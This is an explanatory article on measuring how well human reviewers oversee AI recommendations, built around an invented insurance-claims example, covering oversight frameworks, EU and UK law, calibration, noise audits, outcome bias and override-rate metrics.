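# Measuring the quality of human judgment in AI-assisted work: metrics, explanations, intervention thresholds and incident response

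## Reviewers, AI systems and the duty to oversee

Human oversight is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risk of harm. Insurers, hospitals, banks and employers use AI systems to recommend decisions about people and sometimes to carry out those decisions. Many of these organizations keep a reviewer in the process to correct the system when it goes wrong. A reviewer is a person who checks an AI recommendation or action and can accept, change or stop it. A reviewer overrides the AI by replacing or rejecting its recommendation.

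An organisation can easily show that it employs reviewers, but showing that they judge well is harder and depends first on their place in the process.

### Where the reviewer sits

Suppose an insurance team receives 1,000 recommendations a week from an AI system, each to pay or refuse a claim. Fifty are wrong because they recommend refusing a claim that the policy covers or paying one that it does not. Nobody on the team knows in advance which 50. The numbers are invented, and round to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

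The insurer could require a person to approve each output before any payment or refusal letter goes out. Practitioners call this "human in the loop". The outputs containing the 50 errors would all go to a reviewer, but five reviewers who each work 37.5 hours a week, and do nothing else, would have only a little over 11 minutes per claim.

Alternatively, the system pays and refuses claims by itself while a person monitors it and can interrupt ("human on the loop"). This person watches the flow of decisions and rarely opens a file. If refusals jump from 20% of claims to 35% overnight, they can see the change and pause the system, but fifty errors scattered among ordinary claims would not produce a visible change like this.

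Alternatively, a person can review a sample of decisions after they take effect. If the system makes 50 errors in a week's 1,000 claims, a random sample of 100 will contain five of them on average. The other 45 stand unless a customer complains. The sample lets the insurer estimate how often the system errs and decide whether to repair or withdraw it.

Organisations can mix these arrangements, for instance by having a person approve every refusal but check only a sample of payments. A manager should still judge reviewers' work separately under each arrangement, because a reviewer cannot catch an error in a claim that never reached them.

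### The four results of a review

When a reviewer does check a recommendation, the AI is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or overrides it. Here is one possible week for the claims team, in which a person approves each output.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 910 (correct decision stands) | 40 (reviewer introduces an error) | 950 |
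| AI is wrong | 20 (AI's error takes effect) | 30 (reviewer corrects the error) | 50 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

Because each recommendation has only two possible values, overriding a wrong one gives the right decision. But when the AI recommends an amount or a treatment, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another.

Sorting claims into these four cells requires ground truth, meaning the correct answer to score each decision against. The example assumes it is known. A real team has to pay a senior adjuster to rework the file from the policy wording and the evidence, or have a court settle the dispute. Wrongful refusals are also more likely to come to light than wrongful payments, because a customer whose valid claim was refused may well complain, while one whose invalid claim was paid has no reason to. For some claims, two competent adjusters may disagree, for example about whether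 a pipe leaked suddenly or over months, and there may be nothing further to settle the question.

The reviewers may have let the 20 errors through for several reasons, including missing documents, the difficulty of the task, and automation bias, which is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, adopt an older description of automation bias, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They add that it is especially likely when a system works reliably, because people can then rationally turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, this can develop into what earlier researchers called "learned carelessness".

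The claims team has this kind of system. A reviewer who opens 40 files a day sees two wrong recommendations on average, and if the errors fall at random, about one day in eight has none. A reviewer who accepted everything without reading it would still get 190 of their 200 decisions right in an average week. Sterz and colleagues also describe people who override accurate output because they trust the system too little or are overconfident in their own judgment. This could explain the 40 unnecessary overrides in the table.

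### What oversight is supposed to achieve

Researchers and lawmakers have used "human oversight" loosely, and a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, tried to define it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which presents the resulting framework, defines it as a "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" when an AI system performs a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. A colleague who happens to notice a mistake is not exercising oversight, because an organisation has to assign the role and train people for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe.

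The framework divides oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight means acting on single outputs before they do harm, as when a claims reviewer overrides a refusal. Systemic oversight means examining many cases and changing the system or the way people work with it. An analyst might find that wrong refusals cluster in storm-damage claims and have the developer retrain the model. Compliance oversight means enforcing legal and contractual obligations. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining. One person may fill several of these roles. A claims reviewer who overrides a refusal is doing real-time oversight, and contributes to systemic oversight by then reporting the pattern behind it. Reviewing samples afterwards belongs mostly to the systemic layer, since it can prevent later errors but comes too late for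 claims already refused.

Gaube and colleagues then distinguish three senses in which oversight can be effective, each more demanding than the last:

- Handover. A person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In the claims team, the AI cannot read a scanned policy and passes the file to an adjuster.
- Error detection. A person identifies inadequate output and decides whether to override it. Here the adjuster has to find the 50 wrong recommendations although nothing marks them as wrong.
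- Synergy. People override the wrong output and leave the right output alone (appropriate reliance), up to the point where person and AI together do better than either would alone.

The week in the table shows how much the last two can differ. The reviewers detected 30 of the 50 errors but introduced 40 of their own. The final count is 940 correct decisions, ten fewer than the AI would have produced without review. That count treats all errors as equal, and an insurer might reasonably weigh them differently. If the 30 corrections reversed wrongful refusals for sick customers and the 40 mistakes were small overpayments, the review was probably worth having. A manager who looked only at the errors caught would not see any reason to ask whether it was.

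### Four things a reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues also treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, but they define effectiveness in terms of the person overseeing. They hold that a person oversees effectively if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A reviewer on the claims team could lack any one of these and still have the other three.

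Causal power means that the reviewer can make a relevant difference. A reviewer lacks it if the payment system executes the AI's recommendations at noon but receives the reviewer's overrides at five. Sterz and colleagues call such ineffective controls "pseudo-options" and give the example of a stop button that does not work.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it. A reviewer lacks it if their screen shows the recommendation and a confidence score but not the policy wording or the photographs of the damage. A reviewer who has the whole file but reads the recommendation first may also lack it. Sterz and colleagues warn that a prediction seen early can act as an anchor and draw attention to the evidence that agrees with it. Gaube and colleagues divide epistemic access into three parts that a manager can check: whether the information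 is available, whether the reviewer notices it, and whether the reviewer interprets it correctly.

Self-control means that the reviewer can choose a course of action and follow it through. A reviewer at the end of a double shift, on the two-hundredth near-identical windscreen claim, may have full authority and a complete file but be unable to concentrate. Sterz and colleagues count this as a failure of the oversight, not just of the individual. Oversight is ineffective if the job is so dull that a normal person cannot help losing concentration.

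Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests. A reviewer who gets a bonus for cutting claims costs has a reason to approve wrongful refusals. Accountability can also discourage intervention, because people who must file a report after each override may avoid overriding when they doubt they could explain it well.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility for an outcome, though they caution against reading this as a legal test. An insurer therefore cannot fairly blame the reviewer whose overrides arrive after the payment run. Gaube and colleagues describe the wider danger as an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

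The account requires "sufficient" causal power and knowledge, but what suffices varies with the context, a weakness its authors acknowledge. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it a given context requires. The four conditions work well as a manager's inspection list, because a missing permission or a bad bonus scheme is visible before anyone is harmed, but they cannot show how many of the 50 errors get through.

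### What the law asks

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 applies to the provider, which develops the system. As Sterz and colleagues summarise it, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and must identify measures that enable the deployer, the organisation using the system, to carry out that oversight. Under the same article, the person overseeing the system must be able to, among other things, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article expressly addresses incentives such as bonuses.

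These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems inside regulated products. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists human oversight among the postponed obligations. The claims team may fall outside the high-risk rules altogether, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not claims handling.

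Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, which a refused insurance claim plausibly has. The word "solely" makes the quality of human review a legal question. In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) recounts that European regulators insisted in their guidelines on meaningful human involvement, "not a token review", so rubber-stamping every score does not take a decision outside Article 22.

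The United Kingdom relaxed its law on 5 February 2026 to permit significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, with tighter limits on the use of special category data, such as health data. The law still tests whether a decision is "solely automated". *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance issued on 31 March by the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, explains this as the absence of meaningful human involvement. Slaughter and May's commentary, *New ICO guidance on ADM*, picks out two requirements. The reviewer must be "suitably trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations, and risks", and must act before the decision is applied to anyone. Ad hoc spot checks do not count. On that reading, an insurer that only samples claims afterwards is making solely automated decisions and owes its customers the safeguards. An insurer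 whose staff merely watch a dashboard is probably in the same position.

As far as the public record shows, the guidance is still a draft. Consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still referred to the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. After speaking with 30 employers, the regulator concluded that many of those automating recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions, as quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

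None of these rules sets a pass mark. Sterz and colleagues read Article 14 as setting a minimum level of effectiveness, but the article gives no figure for it. The Act requires providers to declare the accuracy of high-risk systems, but not of the people who check them. The UK regulator came closer to a measure. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes its advice that organisations flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. But a flawless reviewer on the claims team would agree with the AI 950 times in 1,000, so frequent agreement alone cannot distinguish a token review from an excellent one. Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR gives a manager whose reviewers caught 30 of 50 errors a figure to compare that result with.

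## What counts as good judgment

A manager looking for such a figure must first decide what it should measure. In *Noise*, a book on inconsistency in professional decisions, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) argue that people should aim for the process that would produce the best judgments over many similar cases. By that standard, a claims reviewer judges well if their method gives the best results possible across many similar claims, given the available evidence and time.

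Managers can easily mistake a good outcome, agreement with the AI, or speed for good judgment. A good outcome may be luck, and a reviewer who agrees with the AI may not have checked its answer. A reviewer who accepts a windscreen claim in 40 seconds may have seen thousands like it, or may not have looked at the photograph.

People can also grow more confident without any check on whether their confidence is justified. An underwriter quoted in *Noise* said that as a newcomer she discussed 75% of her cases with her supervisor, but after a few years she no longer needed to because she had become surer of her own judgment. She gave no sign of having compared her decisions with her colleagues'. *Noise* suggests that people feel sure when the facts of a case seem to fit together, and that they can feel just as sure about an invented case with no answer.

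Good judgment has four components: accuracy, calibration, consistency and soundness of reasons. A reviewer can be strong in one and weak in another, so a manager needs to look at each.

### Accuracy

For a decision to pay or refuse, accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right. In the example week, the claims team's accuracy was 94%, compared with 95% for the AI alone. For a decision about how much to pay, the error is the difference between the amount paid and what the claim is worth, so an adjuster who pays $9,000 on a claim worth $10,000 is off by $1,000.

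A reviewer's accuracy depends on the difficulty of the claims as well as the reviewer's skill. Suppose two equally skilled reviewers each get 98% of simple claims and 80% of disputed claims right. One receives 150 simple and 50 disputed claims in a week and decides 187 of the 200 correctly (93.5%). The other receives 50 simple and 150 disputed claims and decides 169 correctly (84.5%). A manager who ranked them by overall accuracy would penalise the second reviewer for handling harder claims. Comparing reviewers within each type of claim avoids this problem. Assigning claims at random also avoids it if the period is long enough for the mix to even out.

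### Calibration

Two reviewers can both decide to pay a claim, even though one is nearly certain and the other is almost guessing. The difference matters because a reviewer who knows when they are unsure can ask a colleague or request another document. Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. To measure it, the insurer has to ask reviewers to write down the probability that they are right before they learn the answer.

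The usual score comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the result:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Here N is the number of cases, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

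Suppose two claims handlers, Asha and Ben, each estimate the probability that the policy covers a claim. A senior adjuster later establishes the right answers.

| Claim | Covered? | Asha's estimate | Squared gap | Ben's estimate | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 3 | No | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
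| 5 | No | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mean | | | 0.108 | | 0.200 |

If both handlers pay whenever their estimate is above 50%, they make identical decisions and get four of the five right. Asha scores better because she was doubtful about claim 5, which both got wrong, while Ben was certain.

Neither handler can expect to gain by exaggerating. If Asha believes a claim is 70% likely to be covered and writes 0.7, her expected score is 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). If she writes 1.0 to look decisive, her expected score rises to 0.30, which is worse.

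The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well a handler separates valid claims from invalid ones. A third handler who wrote 0.6 for every claim would be perfectly calibrated on these five, since three of them (60%) are covered, but would score 0.24, worse than Ben, because the estimates would be the same for valid and invalid claims. To measure calibration alone, a manager can group similar estimates and compare each group with the results. Kahneman and his co-authors give the example of a forecaster who rates 100 election candidates as 70% likely to win. If 70 of them win, the forecaster is using the scale well, although nobody can call any single estimate right or wrong.

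Five cases are far too few to rank anyone. If claim 5 had turned out to be covered, Ben would have scored a perfect 0 and Asha 0.068.

When errors are rare, a reviewer can score well without identifying any of them. Suppose the insurer asks for the probability that the AI's recommendation is wrong, and a reviewer writes 5% on all 1,000 files. If 50 of the recommendations are wrong, that reviewer scores 0.0475, which looks excellent. A manager should therefore compare each reviewer's score with the score that 5% on every file would produce.

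### Consistency

If two reviewers would decide the same claim differently, the customer's result depends on which reviewer gets it. *Noise* is named after this unwanted variation. Errors in opposite directions do not cancel when they fall on different customers. An insurer that overpays one claim by $2,000 and underpays another by $2,000 has made two mistakes, even though its average payment looks right.

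A noise audit makes the variation visible by having many people judge the same cases. *Noise* describes the procedure in detail, and for the claims team it would run as follows:

1. The insurer chooses reviewers who are interchangeable, meaning that any of them could have received the file.
2. Respected claims experts write realistic case files. The cases have to be credible, because people will attack them if the results are embarrassing.
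3. Executives agree in advance to accept the findings. They write down how much disagreement they expect and how much they would tolerate.
4. All the reviewers judge the files at the same time, separately and without conferring. Managers describe the exercise as a study of decision-making and avoid the word "noise". Nobody in the organisation sees an individual's answers.
5. When they have finished every case, the reviewers explain which facts influenced them.
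6. Analysts measure the disagreement and look for its causes, such as gaps in training or unclear procedures.

The measure in the book is the difference between two people's figures as a percentage of their average. If three reviewers value the same fire claim at $8,000, $10,000 and $12,000, the three pairs differ by 22%, 18% and 40%, and the median difference is 22%.

In one audit of this kind, executives at an insurance company wrote five representative cases for underwriters, who set premiums, and five for claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost. Each employee judged two or three cases independently, without knowing the purpose. Most executives expected two employees' judgments of the same case to differ by 10% or less. The median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters. A 55% difference means that one underwriter quotes $9,500 and another $16,700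 for the same risk, and half of the pairs differed by more than that. One senior executive estimated that noise in underwriting cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but this was not a finding of the audit. On the Freakonomics podcast, Kahneman rounded the result to 50% and applied it to payouts, saying that if $20,000 is fair, one adjuster might say $15,000 and another $25,000.

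The executives' expectation was typical. When 828 senior executives from various industries were asked what they would expect, the median answer was also 10%. An asset management firm then ran its own exploratory audit, in which 42 experienced investors valued the same stock from a one-page description, and the median difference between their valuations was 41%.

The paper argues that people who disagree this much about simplified cases would disagree even more about real ones. This is plausible but not certain, because an adjuster working on a real file can phone the claimant or consult a colleague, which might reduce the disagreement. The argument is stronger for claims reviewers who work alone from a screen, because the audit closely resembles their job.

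strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of the book, sets out the forms that noise can take. Level noise is variation in people's averages: given the same files, one reviewer refuses 30% and another 15%. Pattern noise is variation in how people respond to particular cases, as when one reviewer is strict about water damage and another about theft. Occasion noise is variation within one person, who might refuse a claim on Monday and pay an identical one on Friday. A manager who finds level noise can ask the team to agree on how strict to be. Pattern noise may call for guidance on specific types of claim.

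In an audit of AI-assisted work, the insurer should also give half the reviewers the files without the AI's recommendation. If every reviewer sees the recommendation first, they may agree with one another because they are all following it. *Noise* describes a school admissions office that used to hide the first reader's rating from the second. The office stopped because hiding the ratings "resulted in so many disagreements". Showing the ratings presumably hid those disagreements from the school without resolving them.

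A noise audit measures how much reviewers differ on the same cases, so an insurer can run one without knowing the right answer to any of them. However, the audit cannot show whether the reviewers are right, because five reviewers who all wrongly refuse every storm claim would still be perfectly consistent.

### Soundness of reasons

Accuracy, calibration and consistency concern the answers people give. To judge how a reviewer reached an answer, an assessor needs a record of the work and a written rubric (a list of criteria with a description of each mark). The following rubric is an invented example for the claims team.

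| Criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence consulted | Read only the AI's recommendation | Read part of the file | Read the policy wording and every document relevant to the decision |
| Alternatives considered | Named no other possible decision | Named another possible decision | Named another possible decision and gave evidence against it |
| Rationale recorded | Wrote nothing | Wrote a general reason, such as "not convinced" | Cited the policy clause and the facts that decided the claim |

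Suppose the AI recommends refusing a burst-pipe claim because it classifies the leak as gradual. A reviewer opens the whole file and overrides the refusal. Their note cites the clause on sudden damage and the plumber's description of a clean fracture. It mentions that the leak might have been gradual but does not explain why the reviewer rejected that possibility. The assessor gives 2 for evidence, 1 for alternatives and 2 for rationale, a total of 5 out of 6.

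However, a total can hide a zero on one criterion. A reviewer who read only the recommendation but wrote a fluent note could score 0, 2 and 2, the same total of 4 out of 6 as someone who did reasonably well throughout. The insurer could prevent this by requiring at least 1 on every criterion. Where possible, it should also base the evidence mark on the system's log of opened documents, although a reviewer can open a document without reading it.

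Written reasons are an incomplete account of judgment even when the reviewer is honest. Kahneman and his co-authors ask readers to estimate an invented executive's chance of keeping his job. They point out that a reader explaining the estimate would mention a few striking facts, which would not fully account for it. A rubric is therefore better for checking whether a reviewer did the necessary work than for reconstructing their thinking.

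Assessors may also disagree about the marks. Suppose two assessors each pass 90 of the same 100 files. They both pass 84, both fail four, and disagree on the other 12, so their agreement is 88%. Two assessors who each passed 90% of files at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. Here it is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, which means the assessors achieved only a third of the possible improvement.

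The closest evidence on how well assessors agree comes from ratings of people, and it is discouraging. Citing the book, strategy+business reports that two interviewers who meet the same job candidate have a 62 to 65% chance of rating them similarly, and that noise unrelated to actual performance accounts for 70 to 80% of the variance in employee appraisals. Neither figure comes from testing a rubric like the one above, and a claims file is more fixed than a job candidate. Still, an insurer cannot assume that its assessors agree better. It can check cheaply by having two of them mark the same 100 files without seeing each other's scores.

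To narrow the differences, *Noise* suggests that assessors score each aspect separately before forming an overall view, so that a good impression of one does not influence the score for the next. It also suggests comparing files with familiar examples, because people are better at comparing two things than at placing one on an abstract scale. For the claims team, that means attaching a real file to each mark in the table.

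### Three hard cases

Suppose the insurer pays the burst-pipe claim and discovers months later that the customer forged the plumber's report. The override was an error, and a measure of accuracy should count it as one, but the reviewer may still have judged well. If 95 of 100 such reports are genuine and nothing in this one looked wrong, a reviewer who trusts them will decide correctly 95 times. If the report named a firm the insurer already knew to be fictitious, the reviewer missed evidence they had and judged badly.

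A careless approval can be poor judgment even when it turns out right, because the standard is the best result that the evidence and time allow. Accepting everything unread would give 950 right decisions in 1,000, while a reviewer who read the files, corrected 30 errors and introduced ten would get 970 right. If reviewers can do that, the unread approval is poor judgment. If even careful reviewers cannot beat the AI on some type of claim, such as windscreens, the insurer might reasonably stop reviewing those claims one by one. That would be a decision about the process, and an individual reviewer should not make it secretly by skipping the file.

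Sometimes two experts disagree and there is no correct answer. Suppose an insurer has to decide how much to offer a customer as an apology for a delay. One manager might say $100 and another $150, and no later discovery could prove either right. *Noise* calls such decisions evaluative judgments and argues that people still expect disagreement about them to stay within limits, so an offer of $5,000 would need explaining. Accuracy and calibration do not apply here, but the insurer can still check whether each manager treats similar delays alike and gives sound reasons. Even if both managers pass both checks, the insurer may set a standard amount, because customers with the same complaint have a fair claim to the same treatment.

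When two insurance adjusters disagree about whether a pipe leak was sudden or gradual, at least one of them is wrong, because the pipe failed in one way or the other. That is true even if nobody can tell which adjuster is wrong.

### Why people judge decisions by their outcomes

A manager who learned of the forged report might think less of the reviewer, even after accepting that nobody could have spotted it. That would be outcome bias, the tendency to let a result change one's view of a decision when the result is no evidence of the decision's quality. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested for it by telling people everything the decision-maker knew and varying only the outcome.

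In one experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and extend his life expectancy by five years, but that killed 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. Seven of the eight students asked afterwards said that outcomes should not count, but those seven had still rated decisions higher when the outcome was good.

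In another experiment, Baron and Hershey used a fair roulette wheel to decide a gamble, so that no one could suspect the decision-maker of having private knowledge. A man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected the ratings even when he took the certain $200. People then rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

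In another experiment, 111 students said how willing they were to let another student choose between two decks of cards for them. In some versions, the other student first drew from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black, then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching made more sense after a loss, since a losing card was evidence against the unknown deck. Yet among those who saw the student lose, three became more willing to hand over the decision and 12 became less willing. Among those who saw the student win, 13 became more willing and one became less willing.

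These were small groups of students, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The researchers tested only one scenario. They also gave every participant an outcome, so they could not tell whether success raised ratings or failure lowered them.

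Most of these participants, unlike the students in 1988, thought that the outcome should count. Only 44 people said that it probably or definitely should not, and even they rated the decision higher after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96). An insurer therefore cannot rely on telling assessors to ignore outcomes, and should have them complete the rubric before they learn how the claim ended. Ratings also varied more after failure. When a physician made the decision, the standard deviation was 0.84 after success and 1.55 after failure, so knowing about a bad outcome may make assessors' marks less consistent as well as harsher.

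Outcomes can still be fair evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey point out that an observer who does not know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as a sign of a bad decision. Results from a series of similar decisions can also correct someone's beliefs about the odds. A manager who sees only "override" and a payment is in that observer's position. When the reviewer records the evidence more fully, the manager has to infer less from how the claim turned out.

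### Scoring results or scoring process

The case for scoring results is that customers and insurers bear the consequences of a decision, however careful the reasoning behind it. A reviewer can learn to write impressive notes without making better decisions, but faking 500 correct decisions is much harder. Luck also matters less as the number of decisions grows.

A week's figures for one reviewer may still depend heavily on luck. Suppose a reviewer sees 200 files, ten of them with a wrong AI recommendation, and has an independent 60% chance of correcting each error. The reviewer will correct six on average, but with no change in skill, they will correct four or fewer in about one week in six and eight or more in about one week in six. A manager who reacts to each week's total will praise or blame the reviewer for results that are due to chance. Collecting more weeks of data reduces the problem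 but delays help to a reviewer who needs it, and for some decisions a dependable answer never becomes available.

An assessor can score the process in a single file on the day of the decision, without waiting for the outcome, and tell the reviewer how to improve, for example by reading the exclusions before accepting a refusal. This also works for claims with no known answer. *Noise* reports that scholars of decision-making favour judging the process over judging the outcome of a single case, while employers usually reward people whose judgments match outcomes.

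Whoever chooses the rubric's criteria may choose the wrong ones. Recording alternatives takes time and may not improve accuracy on simple claims. An experienced adjuster might recognise a suspicious invoice at once but struggle to explain how. If the insurer never compares rubric scores with results, it could train its team in a useless routine. It can test the rubric on claims where a senior adjuster has established the answer. If decisions in files scoring 5 or 6 are right no more often than those in files scoring 2 or 3 on claims of similar difficulty, the insurer has no evidence that the rubric measures anything that improves decisions.

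Judging by results and judging by process conflict mainly over single decisions and small numbers of cases, because results over hundreds of similar cases are good evidence about the process. Results should carry most weight when decisions are frequent and similar and reliable answers arrive soon, as with whether a windscreen policy was in force. Process should carry most weight for rare or disputed decisions, such as the gradual leak, and whenever a manager assesses how one reviewer handled one claim. The insurer may still have to pay and apologise for a wrongful refusal, even if the reviewer reasoned well.

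## What override and reliance figures show

Claims software usually logs what each reviewer does. From the log, a manager can calculate how often reviewers approve a recommendation, how often they override or edit it, and how long they keep the file open, without knowing the right answer to any claim. In the example week, the reviewers approved 930 recommendations and overrode 70, so their override rate, the share of reviewed cases in which they overrode the AI, was 7%. A manager could not tell from the log alone that 40 of those 70 overrides were mistakes.

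Anyone counting overrides first needs a rule for which edits qualify. Software may file two edits as "approved with changes" even though one only corrects a misspelt name in a refusal letter and the other replaces the decision by raising a payment from $900 to $9,000. The insurer could count any change to the decision or the amount as an override and ignore other edits.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

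Every override either corrects a wrong recommendation or rejects a right one, and the override rate adds the two together:

Override rate = (error rate × catch rate) + (share of correct outputs × false override rate)

The error rate is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and the false override rate is the share of correct outputs they override. For the example week, the formula gives (5% × 60%) + (95% × 4.2%), or about 3% + 4%.

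Now suppose that Reviewer A and Reviewer B each receive 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 20% |
| Right recommendations overridden | 10 of 950 | 40 of 950 |
| False override rate | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Correct final decisions | 980 (98%) | 920 (92%) |

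A manager who saw only the override rates could not tell these reviewers apart. The AI alone would get 95% right, so on balance A's reviews prevent 30 mistakes and B's add 30.

The last row applies when an override reverses a yes-or-no answer. If the AI recommended amounts instead, and A replaced ten of the 40 wrong ones with other wrong amounts, only 970 final decisions would be correct.

A and B are not unusual cases. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) derives the range of final accuracy possible for any override rate. By its formulas, if the AI is right 95% of the time and a reviewer overrides 5% of its outputs, final accuracy can be anywhere from 90% to 100%. It is 100% if the reviewer overrides exactly the 50 errors, and 90% if the reviewer overrides only correct recommendations. A reviewer who overrode a random 5% of the files could expect 90.5%.

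If a manager knows the AI's error rate, a very high override rate is enough to show that a reviewer is less accurate than the AI. This is certain when the reviewer overrides more than twice as many recommendations as the AI gets wrong. For example, if 50 recommendations are wrong and the reviewer overrides 120, the reviewer rejects at least 70 correct recommendations and fixes at most 50 wrong ones.

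Reviewer B overrides 20% of the wrong recommendations and only 4.2% of the right ones, so B can tell them apart to some extent. But the right ones outnumber the wrong ones by 19 to 1, so a reviewer needs a catch rate more than 19 times their false override rate to beat the AI. The ratio is 76 for reviewer A, about five for B and about 14 for the team in the example week, which is why the team finished below the AI.

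This requirement gets harder to meet as the AI improves. If the AI made only ten errors in 1,000 and A kept the same catch rate and false override rate, A would correct eight errors and introduce about ten, so A's reviews would go from reducing total errors to increasing them.

A reviewer's contribution beyond the AI alone equals the number of correct overrides minus the number of wrong ones. Accepted recommendations don't affect the result, because the AI alone would have made the same decisions. An insurer can therefore measure the contribution by having a senior adjuster rework only the overridden files, 50 for each of these reviewers. The adjuster should not know which answer came from the AI.

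Someone who makes three correct overrides a week may still let 47 errors through. To estimate the catch rate, the insurer must also check the accepted files for errors or add planted cases, which are test files with known answers.

### What the reviewer would have decided alone

The catch rate doesn't show why a reviewer accepted a wrong recommendation. If Reviewer B accepts the AI's recommendation to wrongly refuse a claim, B might have refused it anyway, or might have intended to pay it until seeing the recommendation. Training in the policy wording could help a reviewer who misread the policy, but a reviewer who read it correctly and then deferred to the AI has a different problem.

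Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?*, proposed separating these cases by asking for the person's answer before showing the advice. The person decides, sees the AI's answer, and then decides again. The researchers set aside cases in which the person's first answer matches the AI's, since the final answer cannot reveal whose judgment the person relied on. They calculate two measures from the disagreements:

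Relative AI reliance = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person held firm ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect reviewer would score 1 on each. Suppose a claims handler disagrees with the AI on 50 trial claims.

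| First answers | Claims | What the handler did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler wrong, AI right | 40 | Switched on 30 | Relative AI reliance = 30/40 = 0.75 |
| Handler right, AI wrong | 10 | Held firm on 4 | Relative self-reliance = 4/10 = 0.40 |

The advice helped on balance. It led the handler to correct 30 wrong answers but also to abandon six right ones. The handler kept fewer than half of the right answers that the AI contradicted, and finished with 34 of the 50 claims right. Accepting the AI's answer every time would have given 40.

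Schemmer's group has used two standards for a good result. In 2022 they called reliance appropriate when both measures were better than chance, which would make this handler's 0.40 a sign of over-reliance. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) instead asked whether the person with advice did better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The later standard is closer to what an insurer wants to know, but it reveals less about where the handler goes wrong. Ten cases are too few to settle much by either standard, because the handler's long-run rate of holding firm could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

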